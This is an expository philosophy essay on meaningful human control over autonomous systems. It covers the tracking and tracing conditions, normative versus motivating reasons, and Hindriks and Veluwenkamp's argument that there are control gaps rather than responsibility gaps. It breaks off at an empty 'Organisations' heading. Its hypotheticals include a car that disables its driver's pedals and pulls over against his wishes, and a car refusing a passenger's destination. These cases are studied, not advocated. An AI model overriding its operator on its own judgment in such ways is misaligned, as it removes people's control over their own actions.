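# Frank Hindriks on meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions and the closing of control gaps

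## What do the tracking and tracing conditions require?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, philosophers at the University of Groningen, argue that the moral problem with autonomous machines is a lack of control, and that the much-discussed "responsibility gap", where no one is to blame, does not exist. Yet one of the remedies they propose, meaningful human control, comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft who developed it partly to prevent responsibility gaps.

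### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, starts from the ordinary rule that an operator is responsible for the consequences of running a machine as the manual prescribes, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Through the manual, the manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility. In some cases, we accept that no one is responsible. If a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive, we blame no one and society bears the loss.

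Suppose the vehicle can learn. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to steer. If it then drives into a hole without an operator's command, the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias expected such cases to become more common, since a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors in order to learn. He used the term "responsibility gap" for machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

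The two Mars cases show that a missing culprit cannot be the whole problem, because the first case has no culprit either. Blame must also be called for. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, write this into their definition: a responsibility gap exists exactly if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though one can blame no human being for it. (They define the gap in order to argue that there are none.)

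Blame seems most clearly called for in war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what we would normally call a war crime. On Schieman's summary, neither the engineers, nor the commanders who sent the machine into combat, nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible. The rules of conduct in war require that someone answer for unjustified killing, so Sparrow concluded that no autonomous weapon could satisfy them. We would therefore have to give up such weapons, although Matthias had thought we could not do without learning machines.

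Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, later argued that this gap, which they call the culpability gap, is one of four. The others concern the explanations people owe each other, the explanations public agencies owe citizens, and the readiness of engineers and users to recognize and meet their obligations. They also doubt that learning machines created the culpability gap, because large bureaucracies had already spread decisions over so many people that each had an excuse.

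### A slogan in need of a theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. In 2015 the campaign group Article 36 stated the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that more than a thousand researchers signed an open letter against offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and that Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under such control. The principle drew together several objections to autonomous weapons. Critics argued that robots could not reliably tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate.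 Some thought it wrong in itself to give a machine power over life and death, and some worried about who would be to blame for what it did. But policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what made control meaningful, so they could not derive laws or designs from the principle.

Meaningful human control requires more than having a person "in the loop", somewhere between the machine's computation and its effect. A person whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence much. Even someone who makes a substantial causal contribution may misjudge what the system can do, or be in no psychological state to respond well. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes a system that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a human. If the system gives her too little information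 to assess the recommendation, she cannot know when to overrule it, and we cannot properly hold her responsible for failing to.

Human supervisors also need enough time to understand a situation and respond. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that militaries use such systems because a human would take too long to form a complete picture, which leaves the supervisor hurried, partly informed and inclined to accept whatever the machine proposes. Drivers can face the same problem, and they get no more time to react when a company calls them responsible throughout. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* recounts the death of Jeremy Banner, who switched on his Tesla's autopilot ten seconds before a truck and semi-trailer turned into the road ahead. The car went under the trailer at full speed.

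The law also cannot simply assign responsibility to someone. Strict liability requires little more than a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that convicting someone who lacked these may be unfair, and that such convictions may be hard to obtain.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of the right kind of control on a compatibilist theory from the literature on free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary, perhaps deterministic, causes. They can therefore ask what sort of causal process preserves responsibility when a machine takes over a decision, whereas anyone who bases responsibility on a special human power to escape causation may have to conclude that it disappears whenever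 a machine does so.

The tracking and tracing conditions draw on the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that moral responsibility depends on "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism behind it, meaning the decision process that led to it, meets two conditions.

The mechanism that produces the person's action must, first, be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, if there were strong reasons to act or to refrain, the person would recognise them and act accordingly. Nobody has to be able to bring these other circumstances about, since they serve only to show how the actual mechanism is disposed to work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "moral control" for the combination of two abilities, receptivity to moral reasons in thought and reactivity to them in action.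 An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot go outside, is receptive without being reactive.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that the agent must have taken responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions towards her because of them, and she bases these beliefs on appropriate evidence. If you settle an important question by tossing a coin, you have adopted the coin toss as your way of deciding, so you cannot shift the blame to it. Responsiveness to reasons is not enough on its own, because a brainwashed person's behaviour may respond perfectly well to reasons that are somebody else's.

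Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, drawing on the view in cognitive science that minds extend beyond brains into tools and surroundings. They argue only briefly for this step, and a reader may well doubt that a drone is part of anybody's mind. But the two conditions do not obviously depend on that claim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no stand on whether Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility is right, and they offer the conditions as requirements that engineers can design for. One can accept such requirements while regarding the machine as a mere instrument.

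### Tracking

The first condition, tracking, requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the moral reasons that humans have in the situation. People must be able to demonstrate and check this responsiveness, and it must hold however many layers of software or hardware lie between a human and the final effect.

The meaning of "responsive" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that knowledge requires a true belief and two conditionals: if the proposition were false, you would not believe it, and if it were true, you would. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You fetch a coffee, come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later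 the match resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know, which Nozick explains by the fact that you would have believed the same thing had Federer lost.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a machine. For example, a system tracks the fact that there are children at the target of an attack provided that it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. Because the test concerns what the system would do in situations that have not occurred, a record of correct answers cannot establish whether the system passes.

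Their clearest illustration is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. As they describe it, the program sorted new pictures without fail. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the program had learned to look for snow. To track wolves it would have to meet three conditions:

- Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If someone showed it a husky, against snow or greenery or anything else, it would not answer "wolf".
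- If someone showed it a wolf, against any such background, it would answer "wolf".

The program met the first condition on every picture it received. It failed the second, because it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf, and presumably the third, because it would have classified a wolf on grass as a husky. It succeeded only because the wolves in its pictures happened to be in snow and the huskies did not. A weapon that recognised combatants by a similarly accidental mark could have an excellent record until it encountered a civilian with that mark.

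To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who deploy it, and it must put those reasons into effect. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, and so perhaps a legitimate target, the humans' reasons would change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. A system that fails to do this resembles a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally govern it. The machine does not need a general capacity for moral understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider their account less demanding than some others in this respect.

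The tracking condition sets no fixed level of reliability. Systems that work with probabilities can meet it, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot, for example, should respond more finely to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. The threshold also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent too much tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

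Designers can also change the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. This is in slight tension with the wolf test, which required success in a great variety of possible situations. The natural way to reconcile them is to count only the situations the system could meet where people actually use it. Tracking then depends on both the machine and the place where it is used.

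### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, takes its name from a familiar idea about responsibility over time. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident is too impaired at that moment to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Hardly anyone would excuse him, though, because when he was sober he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had instead slipped a drug into his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person rather than to the driver.

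In the standard case, the person who causes the accident also made the earlier, sober decision to which it is traced. Autonomous systems involve several people, with machines making decisions between them, so the relevant earlier decision may have been made by an engineer or a commander who was nowhere near the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that what the system does be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one human who helped to design, program, operate or deploy it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their role.

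The content of this definition comes mostly from Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. The drunk driver contributes the reach across time, and the extension to other people is new. Veluwenkamp restates the condition as three requirements, which are easier to apply:

1. At least one human agent is present in the system's design history or context of use.
2. That agent has the cognitive and physical capacities that fit the role.
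3. That agent is adequately aware of the role and of the responsibility it brings.

The drunk driver at the wheel meets the first requirement but not the second. Before his first drink he met all three, so the tracing can end with him. If ten seconds were too few for Banner to take over from the autopilot, he too was present but lacked the capacity his role required, and one would have to look for a suitable person among those who designed the car or allowed it on the road.

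The tracing condition requires one person to have both the capacities and the awareness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they are poorly trained and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, and the required understanding exists within the organisation, but no single person has all of it. The condition therefore fails, and in their view a responsibility gap opens.

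This case also counts against the proposal that military planning procedures already ensure enough control, because a procedure can require commanders to know things that they have no way of knowing. Roorda argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons can stay under control with no human involved at the moment of attack, as long as commanders follow a proper targeting process such as NATO's. Others, including Asaro, insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone near the event, but they doubt that present-day commanders would satisfy the tracing condition. Before deployment, a general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular terrain, its resistance to enemy tampering, and whether the staff could shut it down immediately.

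They want such knowledge for prevention as well as for finding a culprit afterwards. Tracing is supposed to ensure that, before anything goes wrong, people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent it. This forward-looking side of the condition is the one Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can use, because they reject the worry about unassignable blame.

### Distant controllers and bad ones

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. A system may therefore ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or other people involved. An automated car should obey the traffic rules set by a public authority, and perhaps some unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not one driver's personal interpretation of them. Santoni de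 Sio and van den Hoven think that whose reasons count can be decided only case by case, by looking at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. Two people who accept the condition may therefore disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they disagree about which norms the car should follow.

The other, less comfortable consequence is that a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals. For example, a commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and still use it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. On their analysis, both conditions hold. The attack traces back to someone who understood the weapon and her own role, and the weapon responded to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that she wanted it to respond to. She is plainly to blame, but meaningful human control did not prevent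 the attack. They accept this, and call such control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. However, her reasons seem to count as the "relevant moral reasons" of the tracking condition only if "reason" means whatever moves a person to act, a reading Veluwenkamp set out to reject.

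## Which reasons should a system track?

In one sense, the commander has a reason for her unlawful attack, since she wants the advantage it would bring. In another sense, the facts give her strong reason not to attack. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open which sense the tracking condition concerns.

### Two senses of "reason"

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it motivates anyone. For example, your grandmother's illness is a reason to visit her. A motivating reason is the reason someone actually acts on. Veluwenkamp follows the philosopher Donald Davidson and treats it as a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire, that together cause the action and make sense of it. When nothing goes wrong, the two kinds of reason match, as when you play padel because you correctly believe it is healthy.

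Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it is going to rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to bring the umbrella but no normative reason, and she even had a normative reason to leave it at home. People can also be right that it will rain but fail to see that rain is a reason to bring an umbrella. Mistakes matter more with a car or a weapon, which might act on somebody's false belief about who is standing in front of it.

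### The proximity scale

Several attempts to turn the framework into engineering requirements had used the motivating sense, or something close to it. The main example is a scale that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019) for cars that can be driven manually or on autopilot. They drew on traffic psychology, which distinguishes between planning a trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls, and on Michael Bratman's distinction between intentions for the present moment and intentions that are part of larger plans. When a car steers right, for example, the driver may intend to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and, ultimately, to do well in her profession. They call the nearer and simpler of these reasons proximal and the more remote ones distal. At the distal end they add norms and laws, which reflect the intentions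 of policy-makers or of a whole society. Because each kind of reason typically belongs to particular people or groups, they hope the scale will show who controls a system, and to what extent.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use it to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to its driver's proximal intentions. He had chosen the autopilot, and the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it responded less well to his intention to arrive safely, because it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored repeated warnings. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

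As an illustration, they suggest that a car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Lucy, who distrusts autopilots, is driving manually through thick fog towards a wreck that she cannot see. Her car swerves around it against her immediate intention to drive straight on, because she also intends to get home safely. John reaches the same place on autopilot, tired after a long day. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it and pushes the accelerator. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the obligation to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. (They add that they are not campaigning for cars like John's.)

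Veluwenkamp objects that intentions, plans and goals are not strictly reasons, and that a person may form plans that conflict with the reasons she has. He finds the same confusion in work on truck platoons by Calvert and colleagues, who use "reasons" for "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior", and in Steven Umbrello's work on smart homes. One of the authors he criticises suggested to him that proximal reasons might be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones. He replies that both kinds occur at every distance. A driver can be wrong about whether this exit leads home, and also about whether an early night will help her career. He therefore keeps the scale from proximal to distal reasons, but wants designers to put normative reasons on it.

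This makes no difference for Lucy, since her wish to get home safely agrees with the facts, but it does for John. On the normative reading, the needs of the injured are a reason for him to stop, regardless of what he wants or what the law requires. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio get the same result only because an obligation to rescue is at the distal end of their scale. If a bad law required drivers to keep moving, a car that followed their sample rule would apparently drive on. They could answer that someone must first decide which reasons deserve to be on the scale, and they call that a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree. But whoever decides it will have to ask what really counts in favour of stopping, which is a question about normative reasons.

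### The addict

The main argument for the normative reading comes from the theories of responsibility on which the framework relies. Philosophers introduced responsiveness to reasons to distinguish people who control their actions from people who do not, such as those who are hypnotised or addicted. A drug addict responds to a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. But she cannot respond to the normative reasons for stopping, such as a better life and more friends. If control consisted in responding to motivating reasons, she would have it, and the theories would fail in the cases they were meant for. Veluwenkamp concludes that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons, and that the framework must too, because it draws its plausibility from their theory.

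Some philosophers hold that people's normative reasons are always connected to their own motivations. Veluwenkamp answers that several of these philosophers mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so a designer who tracked people's actual motivations would still make a mistake.

I think a different step is weaker, namely the one from the addict to the machine.

The addict's whole way of deciding fails to respond to good reasons, whereas a machine is usually only one part of how a person acts. Ordinary brakes respond only to the driver's foot, but the driver is in control because she responds to the pedestrian and the brakes respond to her. Tracking intentions may be enough if a capable person forms them in time. It is not enough when nobody has formed a relevant intention, or when the intention rests on a mistake the person has no chance to correct, as Lucy's did. People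 use autonomous systems largely for such situations, so the normative reading still seems better for these systems.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a difficulty from within Delft. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The facts count against the trip, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse when its passenger wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to set moral limits in advance, so that the car would keep off lawns but would not evaluate its passenger's destination. Veluwenkamp could accept such limits and explain them in his own terms, since an adult's choice of destination is itself a fact that counts in favour of taking him there.

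Another of Kozlovski's objections, that normative reasons often fail to favour a single option, is harder to meet. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they are not exactly equal. A system that tracked only normative reasons would need some further way to choose. Kozlovski also defends the loose use of "reasons" for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, because it lets designers adapt the framework to different settings.

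Engineers have not settled on one reading of the tracking condition. *CARE-Drive* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating AI driving models, describes tracking in terms of the reasons that justify decisions. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead scores each path a car might take by how well it fits the reasons of several people, with a term that discourages ignoring any of them. This scoring makes sense if reasons are what people want, but if reasons are facts that count in favour of an action, a person's bad plan may deserve no weight.

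### Whose reasons are they?

The normative reading creates a problem of its own, because it becomes unclear how tracking could tell us who is responsible. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in determining who that is.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

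It follows that the framework is incompatible with every moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons goes back to Thomas Nagel. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would produce happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and I would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many of their opponents think I have a reason not to steal that concerns my own conduct and holds even if my restraint leads other people to steal more.

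The demand that an account of meaningful human control should identify someone responsible comes from Sparrow's worry about war. Veluwenkamp divides this worry into two questions, whether the appropriate people are responsible and whether we can know who they are. The right people may be responsible but impossible to find, because so many people worked on the system or because its algorithms are so opaque. Minimising casualties is a lofty goal, but if it were enough to put a weapon under meaningful human control, we would have no idea whom to hold responsible if the weapon killed someone unjustly.

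Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify who holds the reasons a system tracks because this shows who is or could be in control. Calvert and colleagues wrote that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. This idea is attractive because it would connect a person to a machine's action even without a direct causal link.

Suppose that classical utilitarianism is true and that a self-driving car has an operator and a designer. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the car swerves to avoid her and injures a cyclist. To use tracking to determine who is responsible, we would have to distinguish the operator's reasons from the designer's and see which the car tracked. But the pedestrian's safety was equally a reason for both, and no set of reasons belongs to only one of them. Motivating reasons would not cause this problem,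 because the operator's wish to get home, for example, is a state of her mind alone.

Strictly, the conclusion applies only to theories on which *all* reasons are agent-neutral. But most moral philosophers accept that many reasons are agent-neutral, and reasons to prevent injury and death are obvious candidates. So even if some reasons are agent-relative, the tracking condition may identify nobody in the accidents people worry about most.

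### Three ways forward

A defender of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp considers this a drawback because it would rule out classical utilitarianism and many other versions of consequentialism, which also have followers outside philosophy. He adds that many people in the debate already write as if reasons were agent-relative, so they might accept this consequence.

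Alternatively, defenders of the framework could return to motivating reasons. These always belong to someone, so the framework would stay neutral between moral theories. However, its defenders could no longer appeal to theories of individual responsibility and would have to justify it in some other way.

Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking then concerns how the system should behave. The system should respond to the relevant facts and normative reasons, whether or not everyone shares those reasons. Tracing alone determines who is responsible.

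This division of labour gives a sensible verdict on the commander. Her weapon carries out the attack despite strong moral reasons against it, so on the normative reading it fails the tracking condition. If her responsibility depended on tracking, this failure would help to excuse her, which is absurd. She is responsible because the attack traces back to her. (One could also count the commander as part of the system. She was able to see the reasons against the attack, so the system as a whole might then be responsive after all.)

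The preferred solution also has drawbacks. It seems to weaken the argument from the addict, which relied on theories that make responsiveness to reasons a condition of responsibility. The best reply is probably that tracing still requires a human with the right capacities, which can include the ability to respond to good reasons. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, though there may be more. If the operator and the designer were both able and aware, tracing leads to both and does not determine how to divide responsibility between them.

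### Duties that come with a role

Perhaps roles could restore the link between tracking and particular people. An operator, unlike a designer, has a duty to watch the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss duties like this in aviation. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that can swerve by themselves. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to them, although he may override them in some circumstances. Beforehand, he must check, or get someone to check, that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, a duty van den Hoven calls a meta-task responsibility. If he neglects this and is later locked into a collision course, he may be responsible for the result, but the responsibility may lie with engineers or mechanics if he relied on them in good faith and they neglected their own part.

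Such duties look agent-relative, since the pilot has a special reason to check his own aircraft. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes commitments that bind a person because of her role, whatever her motives, such as an institution's confidentiality norm. Consequentialists can accept such duties too, arguing that things go better when each person has a definite task. They will add that everyone has a reason to want the pilot to make his check.

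Most of these duties, whatever their basis, contribute little to tracking. A designer's duty to test the sensors is a reason for her to test them, but the car does not respond to that duty when it brakes for a pedestrian. Finding out who should have made sure that the car could brake is a matter of tracing, because it depends on people's roles, knowledge and abilities. A system that acts for one person in her role may be an exception. If a doctor's software blocks the release of a patient's records, it tracks that doctor's duty. Veluwenkamp's division of labour looks right for a car on a public road, which acts among many people with overlapping reasons.

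A few months before his paper was published, the framework's defenders had taken a position that he does not list among his three. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) still count intentions, goals and plans as reasons, and they hold that tracking and tracing both bear on how suitable a person is to carry responsibility. But they place the exact amount and nature of that responsibility outside the theory, which they say depends on further philosophical, cultural and social considerations. In effect, they expect less of the framework than he assumes in his first premise. This protects them from much of the argument, though anyone who shares Sparrow's worry will still want to know whom to hold responsible.

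Veluwenkamp did not think the framework's value depended on that worry. Someone who denies that responsibility gaps exist, as he and Hindriks later did, can restate both of his questions about responsibility as questions about control. He writes in a footnote that even without such gaps, we would need meaningful human control to ensure that the correct person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

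## What is a control gap, and how does meaningful human control help to close it?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that we should worry instead about machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

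### Blameless harms and indirect blame

In their 2024 article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. One mistake is to infer from a terrible outcome that blame must be fitting, even though the agent may have a justification or an excuse, or be exempt. Someone has a justification for breaking a promise to help a friend move if her own mother urgently needs care. Dizziness, coercion and innocent ignorance are excuses. Young children are exempt from blame because they cannot yet respond to moral reasons well enough.

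Sparrow supported his worry about autonomous weapons by observing that a human who did the same thing as such a weapon would immediately be charged with war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison an anthropomorphic mistake. They think a self-driving car is more like a young child than an adult driver. When a young child causes damage, we do not think that some blame is missing, though we may well ask whether the parents were supervising the child.

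The other mistake is to stop looking for culprits too early. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent decides and does, from enablers, such as designers and regulators, who make its operation possible. They count organisations as artificial agents too, since people make them. Suppose the safety officers and facility managers at a large industrial plant neglect to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine fails and injures a worker. The people running the plant that day are involved in the accident, but they have an excuse, because installing and checking those measures was not their job. The safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. If a self-driving car has an accident because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame in the same way, even though the car has no operators.

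In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also denies that there is a gap, but holds that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that sometimes no one may be responsible. Indirect blame can also be hard to apply. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on the responsibility of developers, discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Daniel Tigard and raises the question of how measures against designers could track the harm a neural network causes, given that such networks are opaque.

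These points rule out many supposed gaps, but not all of them. Suppose that every engineer, commander and regulator took reasonable care, and an autonomous weapon still killed a family. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this a blameless accident, while Sparrow would insist that someone has to answer for it. To rule out a responsibility gap here, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need an argument about what a responsibility gap is.

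### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the two halves of their definition of a responsibility gap contradict each other:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. Where blame is fitting, we have a reason to attribute it.
4. We have such a reason only if attributing the blame is possible.

It follows from the first, third and fourth claims that someone can be blamed after all. The argument depends mainly on the step from having a reason to blame to being able to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks derive this step from a general principle, defended by the philosopher Bart Streumer, that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. The principle is plausible in simple cases. For example, nobody now has a reason to rescue a sailor who drowned a century ago, however good it would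 have been to save him.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set aside obstacles to blame that are only epistemic. An unidentified hit-and-run driver is therefore not a counterexample, because he deserves blame even though we do not know who he is.

The phrase "can be blamed" raises more problems. People can blame an innocent general, but Sparrow's complaint was that nobody could *justly* be held responsible. The argument therefore requires that somebody deserves blame whenever there is reason to attribute it. Streumer's principle supports this only if the reason is a reason to blame someone justly, and someone who believes in responsibility gaps need not say that we have such a reason. She can say that somebody ought to be answerable when a family is killed, and that it is bad that nobody is. This position is as coherent as regretting that a murderer died before his trial.

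Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that blame is then not "fitting" in their sense because, as they use the word, there is always a reason to attribute fitting blame. This reply saves the argument but makes it apply to fewer definitions of a gap. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow us to attribute and the amount that robust intuitions demand. This definition is not contradictory, since theories and intuitions can conflict. For example, a programmer's moment of carelessness might contribute to hundreds of deaths, and the blame she deserves might seem far too small. To show that such intuitions are mistaken, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have to return to their points about excuses, enablers and the comparison with human beings, which seem to support their case more than the incoherence argument does.

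The argument is also incomplete for organisations. Under the definition, no *human being* can be blamed, but the organisation itself might be. Some philosophers, including David Copp and Philip Pettit, defend this possibility. Blame could then be fitting and attributable even though no human being deserved it, and the contradiction would disappear. This matters less for machines, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that present machines are not the kind of thing one can blame.

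### Control and risk

One can believe in control gaps without accepting this argument. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that an agent exhibits a control gap exactly when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Causal control is the power to bring something about and, unlike moral control, does not require responsiveness to moral reasons. They add "emulate" because a machine that can decide and act may be unable to respond to moral reasons, in which case it should at least behave as if it could.

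The definition makes more sense if it concerns how well moral reasons guide the power an agent already has. A car that steers perfectly but does not recognise a child on a tricycle has a control gap, because its steering does not respond to the reason for swerving. Taken literally, the definition compares two different things and might suggest that an agent could close the gap by acquiring more causal control. But a heavier, faster car has more power over what happens on the road and therefore needs better guidance.

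Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare two drivers to explain how much moral control is enough. The drunk driver is worse at noticing moral reasons and slower to act on them because of the alcohol, so he has less moral control than he should when he gets into his car. He exposes other people to a risk so high that it is morally unacceptable. The sober driver also has an accident, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, but she is not to blame because she was neither negligent nor reckless. They conclude that the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the result. More generally, they hold that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others, where the acceptable level may differ between kinds of agent.

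The drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A machine can likewise have a control gap that hasn't yet caused harm, so engineers or regulators might discover it before anyone is hurt. A responsibility gap, by contrast, could arise only after the machine had done something that warranted blame.

But blame is an imperfect guide to acceptable risk. Suppose a car's sensors fail in a rare kind of fog and nobody could have known this. The engineers have an excuse for the first accident. Yet the accident would be a good reason to keep the car off the road in fog, which suggests that the risk was too high all along. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, and the fog case looks like an exception. It would suit their view better to say that a control gap exists whenever the risk is too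 high, whether or not anyone is at fault. Otherwise they would have to decide who is to blame before they could say whether there was a control gap.

### A machine and its operators

Meaningful human control is one of four ways Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose to close control gaps. They credit this new use of the framework to Hindriks's work on collective agents. They apply it to semi-autonomous machines, which make their own decisions in some situations but still rely on operators. For example, a drone may be able to navigate certain environments on its own but not set its own goals. Such a machine may have little or no moral control, but the system it forms with its operators can emulate moral control even if the machine alone cannot.

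A delivery drone might avoid power lines by itself but be unable to tell an empty field from one where children are about to play. If its operator sees the camera feed, knows about this weakness and has time to send the drone elsewhere, she can notice the reason not to land and the drone will carry out her decision. Without an operator, or if the feed reached her too late, the drone would have a control gap.

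Veluwenkamp and Hindriks include versions of the original framework's tracking and tracing conditions. When the machine decides on its own, it must track the "moral reasons and values that apply in the context" and be able to adjust its behavior accordingly. They expect it to do this imperfectly, so operators have to be able to improve its decisions. To do that, an operator must understand how the machine works and how she can influence it in light of the relevant reasons. What the machine does should also be traceable to an operator or enabler who is aware of this.

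The phrase about reasons that "apply in the context" fits the normative reading of tracking that Veluwenkamp defended in 2022. On this reading, the children in the field are a reason not to land there, whether or not anyone has noticed them or cares. This is an interpretation, though, because the 2024 article does not distinguish normative from motivating reasons or cite the 2022 paper. It also mentions values, which Veluwenkamp had earlier thought useful only because of their relation to reasons. The purpose of the borrowing is better evidence than the wording. If the system is supposed to emulate moral control, the drone must do more than follow its operator's intentions, because a drunk operator's drone might follow them perfectly.

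### Organisations

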